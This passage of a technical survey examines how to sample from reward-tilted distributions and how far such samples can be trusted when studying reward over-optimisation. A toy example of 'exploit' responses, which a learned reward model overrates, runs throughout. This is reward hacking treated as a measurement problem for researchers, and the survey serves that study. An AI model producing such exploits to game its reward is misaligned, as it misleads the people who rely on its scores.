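*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used best-of-n in its main experiments to study how gold reward improves with the number of comparisons available for training the reward model. As a robustness check, it replaced best-of-n with a tilted distribution, computed by reweighting 8,192 base responses to each prompt. Under both methods, gold reward grew in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which supports using best-of-n to study that trend. However, the two methods could share this trend and still give different gold rewards at equal KL divergence. A pool of 8,192 responses will also usually miss an exploit that occurs once in 100,000 responses.

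Experimenters can check for likely disagreement between best-of-n and the tilted distribution by scoring a batch of base responses and plotting log F against r. A roughly straight line over the scores that the references favour suggests that the two will agree, while a few isolated high scores suggest that they may not. The plot cannot show a gap above the highest score in the batch, so in the toy example the rewards would appear to stop at 2 in any batch without an exploit.

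## How samples are drawn from the tilted distribution

An experimenter must draw samples from the tilted distribution p* before labelling them or counting the exploits among them. It is easy to compute p0(y) exp(λ r(y)) for a given response, which is its probability under p* without the factor 1/Z, and that factor cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt.

Generating a response is much harder, because a language model writes one token at a time and the reward model scores only the finished text. Let V(x) be the average of exp(λ r) over everything the base model might write after the partial response x. To follow p*, the next token s must have probability

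p*(s | x) = p0(s | x) V(xs) / V(x)

where xs is x with s added. Before the first token, V equals Z, and for a finished response it equals exp(λ r). Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, point out that computing these probabilities exactly means summing over all possible continuations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ continuations of 100 tokens.

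Suppose that 2% of base responses in the toy example open with "As requested", that 5% of those are exploits and the rest are ordinary, and that no exploit opens any other way. At λ = 2, V is 150 after this opening and averages 5.3 after the others, so the opening's probability rises from 2% under the base model to 37% under p*. The increase comes entirely from the exploits that sometimes follow the opening, and a sampler has not yet generated those when it chooses its first words.

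Some methods avoid V by working with whole responses. Others estimate V and correct for the errors in the estimate.

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling draws a response from the base model and accepts it with probability exp(λ(r(y) − b)), where b is a score that no response exceeds. If it rejects the response, it draws again. Accepted responses are independent, exact samples from p*. This procedure carries out the test in Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading. With b = 4 in the toy example, one sample takes about 30 draws at λ = 1 and 363 at λ = 2.

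If b equals the highest score, the average number of draws is the largest factor by which the tilt raises any response's probability. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) warn in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that this factor can grow exponentially with response length.

The method also requires knowing b. A judge that gives marks out of ten has an obvious maximum, and a log probability can't exceed zero, but a learned reward model's highest possible score is usually unknown. Setting b high to be safe means more draws are needed. In the toy example at λ = 2, raising b from 4 to 6 increases the number from 363 to about 20,000. If b is too low, the samples no longer follow p*.

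Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, accept that error in exchange for speed. Their quasi rejection sampling draws from a proposal distribution q, which can be the base model or something closer to the target, and accepts y with probability

min(1, p0(y) exp(λ r(y)) / (M q(y)))

M is a cap that the experimenter chooses. Accepted responses then follow a truncated target, proportional to the smaller of p0(y) exp(λ r(y)) and M q(y). The average number of draws is M divided by the sum of these truncated values. With the base model as the proposal and λ = 2, the toy example gives:

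| Cap M | Draws per accepted response | Exploits among accepted responses |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 500 | 87 | 8.7% |
| 2,981 (exact) | 363 | 36.3% |

A cap of 55 keeps ordinary, good and excellent responses in the right proportions to each other but removes nearly all the exploits. Eikema and colleagues measure such errors by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of responses. They prove that this distance cannot exceed the target's probability of producing a response whose ratio p0(y) exp(λ r(y))/q(y) is above the cap M. For caps of 55 and 500, only exploits are above M, so the bound is 36%. The bound goes to zero as M grows. Huang and colleagues use a similar truncation in their pessimistic method.

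Truncation sometimes introduces little error. Eikema and colleagues sampled from a Poisson distribution with mean 11 using proposals from one with mean 10. The ratio between the two has no upper limit, so exact rejection sampling is impossible. But the ratio is large only for very improbable values, and the total variation distance from the target fell below 0.0001 while the sampler still accepted a quarter of the proposals.

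A better proposal also reduces the computation needed. To make GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, write text containing the word "Wikileaks", Eikema and colleagues tried as proposals GPT-2 itself, GPT-2 with a prompt about Wikileaks, and a version trained towards the target. A suitable prompt is harder to find for a learned reward, because the experimenter may not know which responses the reward model overrates.

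### Importance resampling

Importance resampling needs no bound on the reward. It draws n responses from the base model, gives each a weight of exp(λ r), and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses this procedure under the name soft best-of-n. With n = 1 it returns a base sample, and as n grows with λ fixed it approaches p*. If n stays fixed and λ grows instead, it becomes ordinary best-of-n. (The paper uses λ for a temperature, which is the inverse of λ here.)

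The probability of returning y has almost the same form as the tilt:

p0(y) exp(λ r(y)) × E[1/Ẑ]

Ẑ is the average weight of a batch that contains y and n − 1 fresh base responses. In a large batch it is close to Z. In a small one, a response with a very large weight raises Ẑ itself, which makes its own selection less likely than it should be. The paper proves that

KL(p*‖pₙ) ≤ log(1 + Var(exp(λ r)) / (nZ²))

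where pₙ is the distribution of the returned response and the variance is over base responses. The divergence therefore falls at least in proportion to 1/n, and the paper shows that this rate can't be improved in general. In the toy example, the bound for n = 16 is 0.09 nats at λ = 1 but 2.2 nats at λ = 2. At λ = 2, it takes 10,000 draws to bring the bound down to about 0.013.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper also gives a simpler bound, sinh²(λ/2)/n, which can be computed without any information about the base model. At λ = 10, bringing this bound down to 0.1 nats takes about 55,000 draws. With a small n, the experimenter can approximate only a mild tilt.

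Like best-of-n, soft best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely. With 16 draws at λ = 2, at most 1.6% of its outputs are exploits, compared with 36.3% under the tilted distribution. An experimenter who mistook these outputs for samples from the tilted distribution would conclude that the reward model's faults did little damage at this strength.

An experimenter who only wants an average under p*, such as the average true reward, can skip the final selection step and weight every response in the batch, which uses more of the information. The earlier robustness check did this with 8,192 base responses per prompt. Weighting also works for responses from another proposal q, with weights p0(y) exp(λ r(y))/q(y). Zhao and colleagues note that these weights would all equal Z if q were the target.

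### Metropolis–Hastings

Metropolis–Hastings considers one replacement at a time instead of choosing from a batch. It keeps a current response y, proposes a new one y′ from a distribution q(y′ | y), and moves to y′ with probability

min(1, [p*(y′) q(y | y′)] / [p*(y) q(y′ | y)])

If the chain does not move, y stays the current response. The normalising constant Z cancels, so only the unnormalised score is needed. After enough steps, the current response approximately follows p*. The approximation becomes exact in the limit if the proposals can eventually reach every possible response and don't force the chain into a fixed cycle.

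In the simplest version, each proposal is a fresh response from the base model. The base probabilities then cancel too, and the acceptance probability is min(1, exp(λ(r(y′) − r(y)))). The chain always accepts a response with a higher score and sometimes accepts one with a lower score. In the toy example at λ = 2, if the current response is an exploit and an excellent response is proposed, the chain accepts it 1.8% of the time.

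This version uses the same information as soft best-of-n, namely n independent base responses and their scores. Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026), in *Metropolis–Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*, prove that for every n its output is at least as close to the target. Their theorem covers total variation distance, KL divergence in both directions, and a wide family of related measures. With few draws, responses with large weights are too rare, and the proof shows that the chain can be matched with resampling so that it never selects a smaller weight. At λ = 2, the toy example gives these shares of exploits:

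| | 16 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-n | 1.5% | 8.2% | 28% |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 1.6% | 8.8% | 34% |
| Tilted distribution | 36.3% | 36.3% | 36.3% |

The improvement requires nothing extra, but it is small until the batch is large enough to contain exploits. If the experimenter knows that no score exceeds 4, rejection sampling does better still, because 1,000 draws then give 2.8 exact samples on average.

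Kurennoy and colleagues developed the theorem for a different target, a weighted product of several policies, each trained for its own reward. They drew proposals from an approximation to this product that takes little compute, made by multiplying the policies' next-token probabilities. In all five of their settings small enough to enumerate, the chain with 9 proposals had a lower average KL divergence from the target than resampling with 9. In three of the settings, it did better than resampling with 51. The theorem extends to reward tilts, but the gains may be much smaller there, because their proposals were built from the policies that define the target, while base responses can be very far from a strong tilt. Neither method can return a response that it never proposed, which becomes a serious limit for long responses.

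### Rewriting part of a response

A chain can also propose small changes to its current response. To rewrite a suffix, it picks a token position at random, keeps everything before it, and lets the base model write the rest again. If every position is equally likely and the base model writes at its normal temperature, the acceptance probability is

min(1, exp(λ(r(y′) − r(y))) × length(y)/length(y′))

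The length ratio corrects for the same position being more likely to be picked in a shorter response. Suppose λ = 2, the current response scores 1.3 with 100 tokens, and the rewrite scores 0.8 with 80 tokens. The chain accepts the rewrite with probability exp(−1) × 100/80, or 46%. Each step generates about half a response on average and uses the reward model once.

Rewriting the suffix can preserve an unusual opening that leads to high scores and test many endings for it, whereas with fresh draws the same opening has to come up again each time. But the steps are no longer independent draws, so the theorem of Kurennoy and colleagues doesn't cover this version. Eikema and colleagues found that, for similar computation, chains making small local edits produced much worse text than methods that proposed whole responses. A suffix rewrite can change much more text than one of those edits, though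 it changes little when the cut falls near the end.

*QUEST* (2024) used Metropolis–Hastings for machine translation, with a target proportional to the exponentiated quality score alone. In the terms of Wang and colleagues, this target is a tempered tilt with α = 0, so its samples would be the wrong reference for training with a KL penalty. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) builds on this kind of sampler to sample from the reward-aligned distribution itself at test time, without changing the model's weights.

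### Power sampling

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, drew from the power distribution, p0^α, to improve a base model's reasoning without training it. Writing

p0(y)^α = p0(y) exp((α − 1) log p0(y))

shows that it is a tilt whose reward is the model's own log probability, with λ = α − 1. Karan and Du mostly used α = 4, so λ was 3.

Their sampler builds a response in blocks of 192 tokens. After adding a block, it makes ten suffix-rewriting steps on all the text so far, then uses the result as the starting point for the next block. A later rewrite can still change an early block. The proposals come from the base model at temperature 1/α, so the acceptance probability has to include their probabilities:

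min(1, [p0(y′)^α q(suffix of y)] / [p0(y)^α q(suffix of y′)])

where q is the low-temperature model's probability for the suffix, given the text before the cut.

Karan and Du estimate the total number of tokens generated as NT²/(4B), where N is the number of rewriting steps per block, T is the number of tokens in the response and B is the number of tokens per block. For an average answer of 679 tokens, this is 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling generates. But the formula is an approximation that assumes many blocks, and an answer of this length has only four. Adding up the tokens from each stage gives about 13.5 times as many.

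On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% after GRPO training. Higher accuracy is weak evidence that the samples follow the power distribution, because ordinary low-temperature sampling, which draws from a different distribution, reached 69.0%.

A follow-up with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026), changed where the rewrites begin. If the strategy of a 1,000-token proof is set at token 20, a uniformly chosen cut falls early enough to change it only about 2% of the time. Zhou et al. instead cut more often at positions where the base model's uncertainty about the next token has just risen. To leave the target distribution unchanged, they include in the acceptance probability the probability of choosing that cut in the new response divided by its probability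 in the old one.

Power samples are not a reference for over-optimisation, because the distribution they are drawn from does not involve a learned reward. The staged sampler is also harder to use with a reward model, because each stage has to score a partial response. Log probability is defined for one, but a reward model trained on complete answers gives no comparable score for the first 192 tokens.

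### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Zhao and colleagues supply the missing scores by training a model to estimate the future reward of a partial response. Their estimate, ψ, is called a twist. The method develops K partial responses, known as particles, side by side. At each token it does the following:

1. It extends each particle by one token, drawn from a proposal q.
2. It gives each extended particle the weight

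   wₜ = [p0(sₜ | s₁:ₜ₋₁) / q(sₜ | s₁:ₜ₋₁)] × [ψₜ(s₁:ₜ) / ψₜ₋₁(s₁:ₜ₋₁)]

   where s₁:ₜ is the first t tokens.
3. It draws K particles from the current set, with replacement and with probability proportional to weight. Promising particles are copied and unpromising ones tend to drop out.

When the base model is the proposal, the first factor in the weight is 1, so the weight depends only on how much the newest token changed the estimate. At the final token, exp(λ r) replaces ψₜ in the weight, and the method returns one finished response, chosen with probability proportional to its final weight.

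The optimal twist is, up to a constant at each position, the average V:

ψₜ*(s₁:ₜ) ∝ Σ p0(sₜ₊₁:T | s₁:ₜ) exp(λ r(s₁:T))

where the sum is over all continuations to the final token T. With this twist, the particles follow the same distribution at every position as the opening tokens of responses from p*.

Suppose the method has the optimal twist, runs on the toy example with 100 particles at λ = 2, and resamples just after the opening. About two particles begin "As requested". Each has a weight of 150/8.2, or about 18, while the others average 0.65. After resampling, about a third of the particles have that opening on average. The chance that at least one of the 100 finished responses is an exploit is about 71%, compared with 9.5% for 100 responses drawn directly from the base model.

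Errors in the twist don't change the distribution the method approaches as K grows, because the final weights use the actual reward, but they can make the method very inefficient. Suppose the twist was trained only on continuations without exploits. It would give the "As requested" opening an estimate of 1 instead of 150, and resampling would drop most of the particles with that opening. Most runs would then produce no exploits, and any that did appear would have a very large final weight.

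Zhao and colleagues train the twist contrastively, raising its value on partial responses taken from approximate samples of the target and lowering it on partial responses to which the current twist gives high values. This is somewhat circular, because the training needs samples from the target, which the twist is meant to help produce. They get these samples by rejection sampling where possible, and otherwise by importance resampling or by running the method with its current twist. Mudgal and colleagues fit a similar estimate by regression on the rewards of continuations sampled from the base model.

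The method generates about as many tokens as sampling K separate responses, but it also evaluates the twist at every token. It can use fewer particles if it chooses tokens in proportion to p0 × ψ instead of from the base model alone. The product of the average weights at each step is an unbiased estimate of Z when the twist before the first token is set to 1, and an experimenter can use this estimate to measure a policy's shortfall.

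### How accurate the estimates must be

A simpler method uses an estimate V̂ to choose each token with probability proportional to p0 × V̂, and never revises the choice. It is exact if V̂ equals V, but small errors in V̂ accumulate. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which the base model writes random strings of a, b and c, and the target is uniform over strings without c. Suppose V̂ is 10% too high whenever the last letter is a. The method then chooses a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 1,000 letters, this adds about 24 a's, or 1.5 standard deviations, and the total variation distance from the target is about 0.55.

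Rohatgi and colleagues correct such errors with value-guided backtracking, which can delete tokens as well as add them. At each step, the method leaves the response unchanged with probability one half. Otherwise, it adds token s with probability proportional to p0(s | x) V̂(xs), or deletes the last token with probability proportional to V̂(x). If V̂ is too high for some partial response, the method is too likely to enter it but also too likely to back out of it, and the two errors balance in the long run. The finished responses then have exactly the right proportions, provided that V̂ equals exp(λ r) for them.

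The guarantee requires V̂ to be within a constant factor f of V for every partial response. For a response of H tokens, the number of steps grows like H²f⁴, ignoring logarithms. A run often ends on an unfinished response and has to start again, which brings the total to about H³, although a modified version needs only about H². For 500 tokens, H² is 250,000 before constant factors. Working in larger chunks reduces H but makes each step require more computation. In the toy example, an estimate of 1 for the "As requested" opening is wrong by a factor of 150, so f⁴ is about 500 million.

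Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for estimates that are accurate only on average over partial responses from p*. It limits how far the method can under-represent most of the responses that p* favours. With ten chunks, an average error factor of 2, and one tenth of p* excluded, the guarantee still allows under-representation by a factor of up to 19,200. This limit may be tight enough for finding good answers by further selection, but it's far too loose for a reference distribution.

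In tests on language models, backtracking generally matched the target more closely than choosing each token once. With Qwen2.5-0.5B writing test cases for Python code, for example, it reduced the error in the length distribution from 92 to 70. These tests used pass-or-fail rewards, not the graded scores of a learned reward model. The implementation also stopped at the first finished response instead of after a fixed number of steps, so the proof of exact sampling doesn't apply to it.

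Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, analyse what sequential Monte Carlo requires of the estimate V̂ for partial responses, which they call the "reward model". They measure its quality by the Bellman error, which compares V̂ for a partial response with the average of V̂ one step later. The true V has no Bellman error, because averaging over all continuations gives the same result as averaging over those that follow each possible next step and then over the next steps. Zhu and Lu require the two quantities to agree within a factor of 1 + ε at every step, with ε of order 1/T for a response of T steps, where a step can be a whole sentence.

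Let L be the most that V̂ can change, as a factor, in one step. With the base model as the proposal, they prove that the total variation distance is at most δ if the number of particles is at least

L⁶ T (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) / (2δ)

For ten steps, L = 2 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 5,500 particles when ε is 0.01 and about 550,000 when ε is 0.1. It is also sensitive to L. If a response opens with "As requested" but turns out to be ordinary, V falls from 150 to 1, and if that happens in a single step, L⁶ is about 10¹³. The number of particles the formula gives is sufficient but not necessary, and 100 were already useful in the toy example.

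The requirement is stricter than the one for backtracking. If each step is wrong by at most a factor of 1 + 1/T, the errors compound over T steps to at most a factor of e, about 2.7, so V̂ stays within a constant factor of V. But V̂ can also stay within a constant factor of V when some steps have larger errors. In the example with three letters, V̂ is never more than 10% from V, but its Bellman error is about 5% at many steps, however long the string is.

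Zhu and Lu also add a Metropolis–Hastings correction to the method that chooses each step once. At each step, their version draws a pool of candidates from the base model, picks one in proportion to V̂, and records the pool's average V̂. The correction uses these averages to accept or reject the finished response. Under the same assumptions, the running time grows with T³ and L, up to logarithms, compared with T² and L⁶ for the particle method. Halving the permitted error doubles the particle method's running time but adds only a roughly fixed number of steps to the corrected chain.

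## How far the samples can be trusted

Most of these samplers would produce the tilted distribution p* if given unlimited computation, but with a realistic amount their output can follow a quite different distribution. An experimenter who mistakes that output for p* may blame the training procedure for harm that the reward model caused. The risk is greatest when rare responses, such as exploits, make up much of p*.

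### How many draws importance sampling needs

Importance sampling estimates averages under p* by weighting responses drawn from the base model p0. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that in many cases importance sampling needs about exp(KL(p*‖p0)) draws. When p* is 10 nats from p0, that is about 22,000 draws per prompt. At 0.05 nats a token, a 1,000-token response comes to 50 nats, which requires about 5 × 10²¹ draws, or about 160 million years of sampling at a million responses a second.

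The KL divergence matters here because it is the average of log(p*/p0) over responses from p*. Call this average L. If most of those responses have a log ratio near L, the tilt makes each of them about exp(L) times as likely, so it takes about that many base draws to represent them. For n = exp(L + t) draws, Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the average relative error in the estimate of Z is at most

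exp(−t/4) + 2 √P(log(p*/p0) > L + t/2)

where P is the probability under p*. With only exp(L − t) draws, the estimate is very likely to be too low, provided that t is large compared with the variation in the log ratio.

In one of their examples, the base distribution is 100 fair coin tosses. The target is a tilt whose reward is the number of heads, and under it each toss lands heads 70% of the time. The divergence is 8.2 nats, so the rule gives about 3,700 draws. The log ratio has a standard deviation of 3.9, so the rule fixes the required number only to within a factor of about 50. Calculating from the variance of the weights instead gives 2.8 million draws, far more than the estimate needs.

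The rule can also greatly underestimate the number of draws needed. In the toy example at λ = 2, the divergence is 2.56 nats, so the rule gives 13 draws. But 13 draws have only a 1.3% chance of including an exploit, even though exploits make up 36% of p*. The log ratio is 5.9 for exploits and averages 0.65 for everything else, so hardly any response is near the overall average of 2.56.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) prove in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that, over a series of increasingly hard problems, the relative error goes to zero if and only if n becomes much larger than p*/p0 at nearly every response that p* produces. Here, exploits are 363 times as likely under p* as under the base model, so n must be far above 363. Even 10,000 draws leave a standard error of about 12% on Z.

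### Failure without a warning

Suppose an experimenter draws 500 base responses for the toy example, labels them, and weights each by exp(2r) to estimate the average true reward under p*. The usual check on such a batch is its effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that the weighted ones are judged to be worth:

(Σw)² / Σw²

The typical result depends on how many exploits the batch contains:

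| Exploits in the batch | Chance | Estimated share of exploits | Estimated true reward | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 0% | 1.38 | 85 |
| One | 30% | 53% | −0.42 | 3.5 |
| Two | 8% | 70% | −0.97 | 4.1 |
| Correct value | | 36% | 0.15 | 3.7 |

The 61% is 0.999⁵⁰⁰. Beh and colleagues give the general formula. If a set has probability q under the sampling distribution, the chance that n draws all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ.

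Most batches miss the exploits and give an estimate of 1.38 instead of 0.15, yet their effective sample size of 85 gives no reason to doubt the estimate. A batch with one exploit gives an estimate closer to the truth, but its effective sample size is only 3.5. Discarding batches with low effective sample sizes would therefore keep the ones that missed the exploits.

The formula is misleading because it uses only the responses in the batch. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) describes the known link between effective sample size and the χ² divergence of the target from the proposal. With the exact divergence, 500 draws in the toy example have an effective sample size of 3.7, but computing the divergence requires the probability and weight of the exploits. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes a variant based on the KL divergence of the weights from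 equal weights. For a batch without exploits, this variant gives 166, which overstates the effective sample size even more than the formula does.

The same failure occurs in long responses without any single dominant exploit. Under the base model, at most a fraction e⁻ᵃ of responses can have p*/p0 above eᵃ, since otherwise the probabilities under p* would sum to more than one. In a batch of a million draws from the base model, the chance that any response has a ratio above e³² is therefore at most a million times e⁻³², or about one in 80 million. But if p* is a tilt 50 nats from the base model, and the log ratio under p* stays close to its average of 50, nearly all responses drawn from p* have ratios above e³². The normalised weights still sum to one, so the batch yields an estimate, but the estimate describes responses that p* almost never produces.

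Chatterjee and Diaconis also criticise stopping once the estimated variance is small. They show that, for any tolerance, this criterion will probably be met within a fixed number of draws that is the same for every problem, even though some problems need arbitrarily many. The objection is one of principle, because their bound on that number is astronomically large. They suspected that checks with normalised weights, such as effective sample size, have similar problems, but had no proof.

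Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest using the largest weight's share of the total instead, averaged over many repeated batches, and accepting n when the average is below a threshold such as 0.01. For batches of 500 in the toy example, the average is about 0.20, so the check correctly rejects n = 500. But the average is that high only because some of the batches contain an exploit. In a batch without one, the largest share is 0.02. Chatterjee and Diaconis also describe a case that defeats the check, in which the base distribution has N equally likely outcomes and the target puts just over half of its probability on one of them. With many draws, but far fewer than N, the largest share is usually tiny and the estimate is wrong. An exploit that the base model produces once in a billion responses would defeat the check in the same way.

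### Limits on any sampler

A better algorithm might find the rare responses sooner, but none can do so in every case. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) prove this in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* for the task of producing a single response that meets a constraint, counting calls to the language model.

Their hardest example is a model that writes D − 1 random bits and then a final bit that makes the number of ones odd, unless the first D − 1 bits match one secret sequence, in which case the final bit makes the number even. The constraint is that the number of ones be even, so only one of the strings the model can write is acceptable. A wrong guess rules out only one sequence, so the number of calls needed is on the order of 2^(D−1), or 5.6 × 10¹⁴ when D = 50.

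The same example rules out a general method for sampling strong tilts efficiently. If even strings get a reward of 1 and odd strings a reward of 0, then at λ = 34 (a penalty weight β of about 0.03) the one acceptable string makes up about half of p*. Anyone who could sample p* efficiently would discover the secret within a few draws, so no efficient method can exist for this case.

Finding a valid string can be hard even when nothing is secret. Botta and colleagues also consider a model that writes random bits, where each bit determines whether to include a number from a given list. A string is valid if the included numbers add up to a given total. Checking a string only requires adding those numbers, but finding a valid one means solving the knapsack problem, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.

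A verifier for partial responses can greatly reduce the number of model calls needed. Suppose the only acceptable string is D zeros and the model writes random bits. Generating whole strings until one passes takes 2ᴰ × D calls on average. If a perfect verifier checks after each bit whether the string can still be completed, and rejected bits are redrawn, the average falls to 2D. For D = 20, that is 40 calls instead of about 21 million.

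Such a verifier is enough to find an acceptable answer, but not to sample answers in the right proportions. Suppose the acceptable answers are the seven three-bit strings with at least one zero, and each should appear with probability 1/7. If we generate each string one fair bit at a time, the verifier rules out a bit only after 11, when the next bit must be 0. The string 110 therefore appears with probability 1/4, and each of the others with probability 1/8. A reference distribution requires the right proportions, so sampling from it is a harder problem than the one in the theorems.

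Estimates of future reward contain more information than a label of possible or impossible, but errors in them can still make the samples badly wrong. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a base model that writes fair coin tosses and a tilt that favours heads, so that each toss should land heads 73% of the time. If the estimate for a partial response always ignores the latest toss, it is never wrong by more than a factor of two. But it is also the same whether that toss is heads or tails, so a sampler that multiplies it by the base probabilities and never revises its choices reproduces the base model. Over 500 tosses, the sampler's output is 60 nats from the target.

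These are all worst cases that the researchers constructed deliberately. They show that no guarantee can hold for every model and reward, but an ordinary reward model may be much easier to handle.

### Slow chains in real models

A Markov chain, which modifies one response repeatedly, may take too long to reach the point where its output no longer depends on the starting response. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (Sana, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in masked language models such as Google's BERT, which predict a hidden token from the text on both sides of it. Each step of the chain hides the token at a random position and draws a replacement from the model's predictions. The mixing time is the number of steps until the chain's distribution is close to its long-run distribution from any starting text.

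Mixing is provably fast when tokens have little influence on one another. A token's influence on a position is the most that changing the token can shift the prediction there, measured by total variation distance. If the other tokens' influences on every position sum to less than 1, the mixing time for n tokens grows no faster than n log n. In BERT, the largest sum was about 1.04 at a temperature of 10 and 0.94 at 11. BERT produces coherent text at around a tenth of those temperatures, so the guarantee does not cover normal use.

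They also prove that mixing is slow if the chain can enter a trap. A trap is a set of texts in which every token whose replacement could lead out of the set is the model's favourite, with a score at least Δ above any replacement that would do so. At temperature τ, with a vocabulary of size V and a trap that holds at most half of the long-run probability, the mixing time is at least

exp(Δ/τ) / (4V)

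With 30,000 tokens and Δ = 20, this is about 4,000 steps at a temperature of 1 and 2 trillion at 0.5.

To find a trap in practice, Sana and colleagues looked at 100-token texts made up mostly of exclamation marks. They sampled 200 texts with exactly 90 exclamation marks, and in all 200 the next step would on average add more. They conclude that the time needed to escape the trap grows exponentially with the length of the text. This is good evidence but not a proof, because they sampled only a minute fraction of the texts on the trap's boundary.

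They also ran pairs of chains on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, starting each pair from two unrelated passages and coordinating the random choices so that the texts would agree as often as possible. Below a temperature of about 1.5 to 2, the pairs typically failed to become identical within 10,000 steps, and longer texts needed higher temperatures. This suggests slow mixing but does not prove it, because two chains can each be close to the long-run distribution without becoming identical. In a looser test on BERT, however, the text moved away from its original meaning in a time consistent with fast mixing at temperatures of about 1 and above.

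It is uncertain how much of this applies to sampling from p*. A Metropolis–Hastings chain on an ordinary language model can rewrite half a response at once, so it may escape regions where a chain that changes one token at a time gets stuck. It is also designed to have p* as its long-run distribution. The masked chain has no such target, because its predictions at different positions are inconsistent with one another. Sana and colleagues showed this by replacing two tokens in both orders and adding up the changes in log probability for each order. The two totals should be equal, and they were exactly equal in GPT-2, which generates text from left to right, but they differed by 0.64 to 0.80 on average in the five masked models.

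A chain for p* can still get trapped. In the toy example at λ = 2, a chain that proposes fresh base responses takes 1,000 steps on average to find an exploit and then stays on exploits for about 570 steps.

### Samplers that barely respond to their strength setting

A working sampler's output should change when the experimenter changes the strength of the target. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) reports that samplers for the power distribution p0^α largely fail this test on real models with about 4 to 7 billion parameters.

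They compared 400 steps of Karan and Du's Metropolis–Hastings method with a greedy search that ignores the correction for how likely each proposal was. As α rose, the two methods behaved more alike and the chains stalled. Rewriting a block of text typically changes its log probability by tens of nats. In the simplest chain, with proposals from the base model, a rewrite that is 20 nats less probable has an acceptance probability of e⁻²⁰ at α = 2 and e⁻⁶⁰ at α = 4. The chain will reject the rewrite at either value, so raising α from 2 to 4 makes no practical difference.

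Ji and colleagues estimate how promising a partial response is by averaging over sampled continuations. Talwar and colleagues point out that the terms in this average can differ by hundreds of nats. When they do, the most probable continuation alone determines the result, again for almost any α.

The third method they tested is Azizi and colleagues' parallel sampler, which is based on sequential Monte Carlo. With 64 partial responses and α = 4, the effective sample size fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens. By the end, the 64 responses came from only 6 distinct openings. On one mathematics problem, the log probabilities of the finished responses stayed in the same narrow band at α = 1.5, 2 and 4. A single problem illustrates the failure but is weak evidence of how common it is.

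Talwar and colleagues then trained a model towards p0^α directly, and its log probabilities did rise with α as they should. They also tried a simple search that generates 16 responses at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable so far and copies them. On the MATH500 mathematics problems, accuracy at α = 4 was:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
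|---|---|---|---|
| Low-temperature sampling | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Parallel sampler | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |
| Keeping the most probable | 70.0% | 76.9% | 45.6% |
| Training towards the target | Failed | 78.4% | 43.6% |

The simple search nearly matched the parallel sampler, although it is not designed to follow p0^α. However, it did worse than the parallel sampler with all three models on a set of graduate-level science questions.

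In the failed run, Qwen2.5-7B's answers became uselessly short as training brought it closer to the target. Talwar and colleagues attribute this to the target, which favours short responses because they have higher probabilities. A calculation supports their explanation. Suppose one very short response has a base probability of one in a million, and the rest of the probability is spread evenly over e¹⁰⁰ long responses. At α = 4, the short response has a weight of about e⁻⁵⁵ and all the long ones together have e⁻³⁰⁰, so the target consists almost entirely of the short response. The other samplers gave better answers because they did not reach the target. Similarly, if a sampler for a reward tilt does not reach its target, its samples might not show the damage that a faulty reward model would do.

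The critique applies less directly to learned rewards. The power distribution tilts by log probability, which can differ by hundreds of nats between long responses. If reward model scores have a standard deviation of 1, then at λ = 2 the log weights have a standard deviation of only 2, and the weights are much less likely to concentrate on a few responses. Changing λ and checking that the average reward changes as expected is still a low-compute test for any sampler.

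### Several chains and known cases

A common check on a Markov chain is to run several from different starting points and compare their averages. If the averages differ, at least one chain has not converged. Agreement is weaker evidence of convergence, because all the chains may have missed the same rare responses. If we run four chains on the toy example at λ = 2, each with 500 fresh base responses as proposals, there is a 14% chance that none of them reaches an exploit and all four give an average true reward of about 1.4. If only one base response in a million were an exploit, the chance would be 99.8%.

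The check is more powerful when the chains start from widely different points. A chain that starts at an exploit will usually stay there for hundreds of steps, so its samples will differ from those of the other chains. An experimenter who doesn't know of any exploits can start some chains from the trained policy's responses, which may contain exploits that base samples miss.

Another check is to run the sampler on a problem with a known answer. Chatterjee and Diaconis recount how Donald Knuth used importance sampling to estimate the number of paths across a ten-by-ten grid that never cross themselves. His estimates fluctuated wildly on the way to about 1.6 × 10²⁴, which was a reason to distrust them until exact computation showed that they were surprisingly accurate.

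For language models, the known cases are usually short responses or small sets of permitted answers, and success on them is weak evidence of success on long responses. At 0.05 nats per token, a ten-token response is only 0.5 nats from the base model, so about two draws are enough under the exponential rule.

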